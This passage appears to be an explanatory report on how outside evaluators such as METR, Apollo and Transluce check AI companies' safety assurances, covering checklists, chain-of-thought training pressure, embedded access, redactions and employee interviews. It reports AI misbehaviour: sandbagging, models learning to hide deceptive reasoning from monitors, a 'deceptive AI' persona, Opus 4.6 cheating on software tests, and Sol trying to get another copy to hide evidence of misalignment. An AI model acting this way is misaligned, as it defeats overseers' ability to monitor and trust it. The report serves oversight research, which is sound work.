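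| No sandbagging seen at any point in training, with monitoring that should have caught it | The model was doing its best | Transcripts from earlier checkpoints, and a test of the monitoring |
| No known reason for the test results to be unusually misleading | The scores mean what they would mean for other models | Only partial evidence, such as private interviews with staff |
| No essential information withheld about the upper limit of dangerous autonomous abilities | METR's picture is complete | Only partial evidence, such as interviews and searches of internal documents |
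| Access good enough to match the best performance seen internally | Full elicitation | Internal scores, with the logs behind them |
| No known abilities that require tools, settings or methods METR lacks | Full elicitation | The set-up of the best internal runs, and the verifier's own experiments |
| Access to the raw chain of thought instead of a summary | METR's monitoring covers the real text | A comparison with the text on Anthropic's servers |

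Three of the ten assumptions concern the chain of thought as evidence: that verifiers see the raw text, that the model has to reason there, and that training hasn't taught it to leave incriminating thoughts out. If one of these assurances is false, the other two lose most of their value.

Many of the assumptions cover only what the developer knows or has observed, so a company that never looked for sandbagging could truthfully confirm that it had seen none. To guard against this, METR also asked for confirmation that suitable monitoring had taken place, but it did not do so for the broader assumptions. Anthropic's assurance that it withheld nothing essential is also something no document could fully prove.

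METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers or reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. A month later, METR could disclose more about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it published a summary of OpenAI's assurances beside the assumptions they supported. Among other things, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically. Asked about its own practices, OpenAI said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

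METR wrote beneath the summary that it had not independently verified these statements and was assuming they were true. It had little time to do more, since it received answers to the most critical questions on 10 November and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. It had some evidence of its own on two points. It tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which did worse than METR's, and it looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. It found none but described the sample as very limited.

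### The chain-of-thought correction

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts, which makes similar behaviour more likely. If the program reads the chain of thought and lowers the score when the text mentions cheating, the model can earn more reward by cheating less, or by cheating just as often without mentioning it. Researchers call this kind of scoring "training pressure" on the chain of thought. A verifier who reads a harmless-looking chain of thought needs to know how much of this pressure was applied.

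One of the three main claims in Anthropic's argument about Opus 4 was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and Anthropic tested this claim by monitoring that reasoning. In its answers to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

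In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training applied "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic added that it had no strict policy against such pressure, though it had moved away from it in its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It attributed the episode to internal miscommunications, which came to light only because of METR's questions.

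The correction did not change METR's overall conclusion that the risk was low, but METR disagreed significantly with one part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception in words, which monitors would catch. METR replied that a model could learn in training to plan deception without writing it down, especially if the training put pressure on its chain of thought. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough.

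Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Whoever fills in a checklist for a large company can only pass on what colleagues believe, and in this case some of them were wrong. A request for details can correct such a mistake because somebody has to check. METR asked for further details in only five areas, and in one of them the original answer turned out to be wrong. Nobody outside the company knows whether the assurances that METR didn't pursue were accurate.

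Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought) describes two further, related technical errors that Anthropic later disclosed. One exposed the chain of thought to the scoring program in about 8 per cent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. It went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, most of them near the end of training. Anthropic was by then trying to avoid such exposure, so an assurance based on its intentions would have been sincere but wrong.

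Similarly, OpenAI has a policy against scoring the chain of thought in training, but a new automated system found that the company had accidentally done so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models' reasoning. It let outsiders examine the argument, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with it.

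Direct evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact text that the scoring program received. With 8 per cent of episodes affected, such a sample has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing no affected episode (0.92¹⁰⁰). It would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, because 100 examples have less than a 1 per cent chance of including a case that occurs less than once in 10,000. Finding that error with 95 per cent confidence would take at least 30,000 examples.

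For large numbers of episodes, the article proposes an automated test in which a program changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the scoring program was reading the chain of thought. The article estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in a few hours and, in a couple of weeks, set up a process that would catch most such faults before training. It acknowledges that these figures are an outsider's guess about a company's internal systems. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its more recent safety arguments and may therefore have guarded it less carefully than other things.

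### Checking an assurance against other people

For the October 2025 review, METR tried several ways of testing Anthropic's answers without relying solely on the people who wrote them. One was to ask Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. An employee who knows an answer is false can then object, and managers who expect their staff to read the answers have a reason to be careful. This works only if the people who would recognise a mistake read the answers and are willing to speak up. In the chain-of-thought case, the relevant knowledge was probably spread across several teams, so a reader might have known about one source of pressure without realising that it contradicted the company's answer.

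METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one conversations. This arrangement was less restrictive than OpenAI's 2026 programme for assessors, in which OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak freely. However, METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and Anthropic's answers.

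One interview is very weak evidence. If one in ten of the suitable employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so in private, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the error. METR would need 22 such interviews to raise that chance to 90 per cent. Volunteers are also not a random sample, since an employee with something awkward to report may be less likely to answer a call from the employer. The two checks also conflict, because the more employees read the company's answers, the fewer METR can interview who haven't seen them.

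METR then asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on, such as the published safety report on Opus 4. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. This answer is somewhat narrower than the question, since an employee could complain that a document is misleading without alleging a breach of the policy. It is also another statement by Anthropic, and it can't cover employees who kept quiet or went to someone outside the company.

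METR also lacked the data to verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation that would be needed to reach a given performance if training methods had stayed the same. Anthropic provided the estimate because its argument relied partly on Opus 4 being similar enough to earlier models for their safe record to be relevant. It later explained how it had estimated the contribution of better methods, but METR could not verify that part either. METR considered these estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. To check such an estimate, a verifier would need training logs and the experiments behind the company's assumptions about better methods.

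METR had more independent help when it asked about early versions of Opus 4 adopting what Anthropic called a "deceptive AI" persona. METR wanted to know what Anthropic had observed and done about this. Anthropic supplied evidence and also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model and could describe what it had seen. An outside evaluator who has worked with an earlier checkpoint is a useful source because the developer cannot revise that evaluator's memory or notes.

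### What METR checked in 2026

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For this review, completed in March, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific passages. These suited the purpose better than a general checklist because each concerned a particular step in the argument. METR marked an issue as "resolved by private correspondence" or lowered its severity when Anthropic's answer was satisfactory.

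Reinforcement learning tasks could teach a model to seek power if their scoring rules rewarded it. Anthropic had scanned its tasks for such incentives. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them, and that a basic human review had found those no more worrying than the rest. METR then reduced its concern from significant to minor. The 4 per cent figure was new and useful, but METR was still relying on Anthropic's account of both the scan and the review. METR recommended that Anthropic test the scan by trying to defeat it, which would produce better evidence than a description of the results.

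Anthropic also volunteered that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model would probably do worse than the reported results. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

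In its own software tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Because of this and other misbehaviour, METR questioned whether Anthropic's tests would have caught everything of similar severity.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March 2026, METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five, but it repeated Anthropic's account that all of them had changed their answers.

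That account was wrong. As with the chain of thought, the mistake came to light when METR asked for the details behind a summary, in this case while reviewing a different Anthropic document. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

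METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that even an accurate count would have proved little. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. METR had now seen the survey questions, but it had read only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but reading the messages themselves would have allowed it to judge.

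METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It agreed substantially because of its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

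For each of its two 2026 reviews, METR published one version about the document it first received and another about Anthropic's revised text. METR recommends the version about the original. It lets readers see mistakes that the revision would otherwise have hidden, and the number of mistakes is evidence of how reliable a company's other statements are.

METR has also begun to ask about companies as a whole. METR (2025) planned regular assessments of each developer, based partly on information it would request. By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was supplying updated answers to key claims from an earlier questionnaire. Reusing questions saves time and makes changed answers easier to notice. But an assurance about one model's training doesn't carry over to the next, so someone at the company has to investigate each answer again for every new model.

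### Good faith and deliberate deception

In its October 2025 review, METR acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Such a developer could prepare consistent answers, encourage reliable employees to volunteer for interviews, and respond to requests for details with plausible summaries. Follow-up questions work well for catching an honest company's mistakes, because the company wants to find them, but a dishonest company would already know the truth and could lie again.

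There are good reasons to assume good faith for now. The known errors look like carelessness or confusion, and the companies disclosed several of them when they could probably have stayed silent. A false written answer would also be risky if many employees knew the truth. Cooperation has given METR information it had no power to demand, and a developer facing hostile procedures might decline to take part. METR describes these arrangements as prototypes that let both sides work out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

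Voluntary disclosure supports trust only up to a point. OpenAI reassured METR by reporting incidents that included attempts by Sol to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, likewise thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading its August 2026 disclosures, assuming the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". A company that admits to embarrassing facts is probably more honest than one that admits to nothing, but the admissions don't show what else it knows. A dishonest company could also disclose moderate problems so that people more readily believe there are no worse ones.

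The record so far also comes from cases where companies had limited reason to lie. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 did not cross the relevant capability threshold, so its own policy did not require the 2025 risk report, and an unfavourable review would not have blocked a release under that policy. Honest answers in a trial run are weak evidence of what a company would write if the truth could delay a product worth billions. METR's freedom to report a problem is also limited. Anthropic could have vetoed both 2026 reviews, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR says neither company changed METR's conclusions, and that it wants to limit such rights to redactions.

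Honest mistakes are already common enough to justify checking a developer's assurances. A random sample of what the scoring program received would have exposed Anthropic's larger training error whether the company was careless or lying. A verifier can therefore ask for that sample, the logs behind the best internal scores, or the original messages behind a survey without accusing anybody. The verifier should start with the assurances that can be checked against existing records and would change the conclusion if false.

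These checks are harder if the developer is deceptive, because the verifier must then draw the sample itself from records the developer had no chance to filter. That requires access to internal systems, which most outside reviewers lack. Even this access would not fully verify the broadest assurance on METR's list, that the developer has withheld nothing essential. The best available evidence for that is probably private interviews with many employees chosen by the verifier.

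## Evaluators inside the company, and what redaction leaves the reader to trust

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer's company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. The evaluator can question employees in person and look through records that a visitor wouldn't know existed. The public sees only the evaluator's report, and the company usually has some control over what the report contains.

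Evidence therefore reaches the public in two steps, from the developer to the evaluator and from the evaluator to the reader. In the invented case of the 50 hacking tasks, suppose an embedded evaluator searches the company's database and finds six runs, with scores between 4 and 12. The evaluator no longer has to take the company's word for the number of runs. But if the company redacts the scores as confidential, the evaluator can publish only its conclusion that the model may have reached the threshold, and readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

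Trusting the evaluator is usually better than trusting the company, because the evaluator gains less from a favourable result. However, deeper access lets the evaluator check more for itself but can leave readers with more to take on the evaluator's word. The records that reveal most about a model's training tend to be the ones a competitor would most like to see, so a company that shows an evaluator more will want to redact more. An evaluator with only a customer's access sees few secrets and can publish nearly everything it finds.

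### How the terms changed during 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is an industry-wide assessment based partly on non-public information from AI companies. According to the report, the companies had no right to approve its publication, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could silently leave the pilot before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR explicitly noted only some of these changes.

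A silent exit can distort a whole report. If six companies joined and the two with the worst results left, readers would see results for four, with no sign that the others had taken part. Readers also can't compare anonymised findings with what a particular company has said in public. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The exit clause may well have made companies more willing to join, but it also makes the absence of bad news in the report weak evidence.

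Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so even evaluators with deep access had to take the company's word for them.

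Anthropic offered more generous terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for a few excluded categories.

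Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because an objection from METR may draw more attention than an embarrassing passage would have if left in.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

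Infobae also reports four conditions that Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's present terms don't meet the last condition. Anthropic's right of approval covers the conclusions as well as dangerous details. Prior review is easier to defend in biology than elsewhere, because a careless detail could help someone make a weapon, but a right to remove such details would be enough to deal with that risk.

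OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors on 16 November, partly to support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo Research published. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could subvert, or covertly work against, their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

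Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a smaller task. It will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored). Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The table compares these two agreements with the summer pilot and METR's access at Anthropic.

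| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One researcher from each | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | Under way by 15 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may see | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
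| What the company may withhold | Material outside the agreed review | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, though Transluce may ask for more |
| Access to employees | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | Employees may talk to METR as to a colleague | Approved employees, and others once OpenAI is involved | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
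| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own findings, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | OpenAI may redact, and the evaluators may not independently disclose it | Narrow categories, which METR may criticise in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, with a right to say if this affected the conclusions |

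OpenAI has said less about its terms for METR and Goodfire. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It would set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Both assessments were still only planned when OpenAI announced them.

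Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. It will embed researchers at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find faults and help correct them. It plans to publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so the project resembles a technical service as much as an outside check. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

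### Whether narrow access is enough

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the November agreements fall well short of that promise, Boise State Public Radio reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

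In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, covering code and infrastructure and including training code. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, replied that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, including those that matter most for testing key safety claims. OpenAI also expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

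Whether an evaluator needs the same access as an employee depends on the claim it is checking. To judge whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, Transluce mainly needs the tests, the models and many transcripts, and it will get at least partial access to all three. It could probably do useful work without reading the company's Slack messages. But the published report will not cover models that only OpenAI's staff can use, which may be the most capable ones.

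The critics have a better case against Apollo's terms. Apollo is supposed to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It will see monitoring records and behaviour that the monitors flagged, but those records can't contain an attempt that the monitors missed, and one such attempt would make the claim false. An engineer who noticed something odd might have mentioned it only in a message to a colleague. Without access to such messages, Apollo can find evidence against the claim but do much less to support it.

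A narrow agreement is more useful if the evaluator can disclose the agreement's limits. Transluce will report what additional access it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declines a request, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not agreed on the details.

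### What employees say

Employees can tell an evaluator things that aren't written down, such as which result surprised everyone or which safeguard often breaks. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts who may speak to Apollo and what Apollo may do with the information. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so the employee could not criticise the company in confidence.

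Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it in writing or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI confirmed this in writing, Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were unavailable or unclear, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

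The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a formal statement forces somebody at the company to check. Anthropic's staff, for example, gave METR an inaccurate account of the training pressure on the chain of thought. A formal statement also makes the company answerable for the claim. But the rule replaces the word of an employee, who might disagree with management, with the word of management. Readers must still trust the developer on any claim that Apollo can't confirm from other evidence.

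The right to disclose a refusal helps, though how much depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless statements. Suppose one in five of the statements Apollo wants to publish would embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI declines to confirm 90 per cent of those. If it also declines 10 per cent of the harmless ones, a refused statement has about a 69 per cent chance of being embarrassing (0.18 / 0.26). If it declines half of the harmless ones, that chance falls to about 31 per cent (0.18 / 0.58). A company can therefore make its refusals less informative by declining more harmless statements. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

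Employees must also feel safe enough to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. All three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

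Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

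OpenAI rejected these accounts. In a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

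Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. The former employees have an interest in defending their reputations and OpenAI in defending its decision, but OpenAI also holds the investigation's findings. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. It did not end the relationship, since it announced the two planned METR assessments in November, but it gave them a narrower scope than METR wanted.

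The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. In their letter, the three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid. An employee who reads that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over sensitive information, but doesn't know what the contact did wrong, may decide to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing individual cases by publishing examples of what its staff may tell an assessor. Evaluators should treat silence in interviews as weaker evidence than they did before October.

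### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether something would soon slow it down. Faster progress could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

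Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic provided data over the same period. Neither account shows that METR spent all of that time in Anthropic's offices, so 11 weeks is best read as the length of the assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the process began earlier in the year and was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The terms that Anthropic announced in October therefore do not describe this assessment.

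METR still had very deep access. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and records of how much code the company and some of its research teams produced. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The scope of the interviews, agreed in advance, was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

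Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met METR frequently, collected and analysed data, and commented on the work. METR probably couldn't have understood the data so quickly without them. But METR still relied on Anthropic for part of the first step, because the people who knew most about the evidence also helped to select and explain it.

The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

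METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure METR also considered very uncertain.

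The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. The index also has weaknesses. It covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

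Readers can check part of the result against the public scores of released models. According to Mowshowitz, those scores alone could also mean that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. That difference is small, since 1.7 lies well within METR's interval. Whether progress jumped once or accelerated lastingly matters more for forecasts, and readers can't settle that without data that only Anthropic can supply.

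Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR gave it a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power. METR had seen no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't see which details changed its mind, or judge whether more information might do so again.

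METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to a German reprint of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also included a table of the main kinds of evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

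Readers have to trust that METR reported its conclusion truthfully and that it weighed the hidden data well. The second is much harder to assess from outside. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data, and METR's own team disagreed about some of it, so another competent team with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate.

McCandlish defended the redactions while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is plausible, and METR presumably doesn't want to speed up a race either. But the same redactions also protect commercial secrets, so readers can't tell which ones would have been necessary for safety alone.

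A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, by only summarising it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, says that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on internal tests and surveys that Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. In 2025, METR read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and judged that the public version marked its redactions accurately and that they were justified on balance. Readers can therefore have more reason to trust a report whose redactions an outsider has reviewed than an unredacted report that summarises evidence no outsider has reviewed.

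### Who chooses and supports the evaluator

Readers who have to rely on an evaluator's judgement need to know who chose the evaluator and who supports it. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, which experts consider a threat to independence, according to CNA. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those banks can't choose their examiners or replace them with a firm they prefer.

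The comparison is also weak on staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell gives no figures, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point, since its 1,300 transcripts alone would have taken one person decades to read. Six people can examine a few well-chosen claims thoroughly, but they can't vouch for everything that happens at the company.

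OpenAI also approves individual assessors in many cases. For Transluce, it can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, especially for an evaluator that works with several rival companies. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026, although METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a company could use the same grounds to exclude an expert it expects to be critical. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing how many of their proposed staff the company rejected and on which grounds.

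Direct payment is less of a problem in these arrangements than in much commercial auditing. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR relies on donations, and its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. AI companies do give METR access and tokens (computing credits for running models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

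METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1 per cent of that, so METR could probably afford to lose such gifts. But donors cannot give METR another look at Anthropic's unreleased models, and an evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

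In October, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, five months after METR (2026) had publicly found part of Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. This suggests that METR did not lose its access to Anthropic by criticizing it. However, this is only one case, and the criticism concerned a risk that METR agreed was very low.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a company is a poor choice as the only judge of a developer's safety when that developer has wanted to buy it and it does technical work for the developer's researchers.

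Some of these problems would matter less if more than one outside party read the unredacted evidence. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those on models used only inside OpenAI, to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of the company's management and could notice if a redaction hid something important, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. A government body or a second evaluator with the same access as METR could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors, and could publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

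## How an audit report can state what it did not verify

An evaluator's accurate report can still mislead readers who can't tell which findings come from the evaluator's own tests and which rest on the developer's word. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, because they check a company's accounts largely with records and explanations the company supplies. Their professional standards cover how much confidence a report may express, how far an auditor may rely on managers' statements, and what the auditor must write when a company withholds evidence.

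### Limited and reasonable assurance

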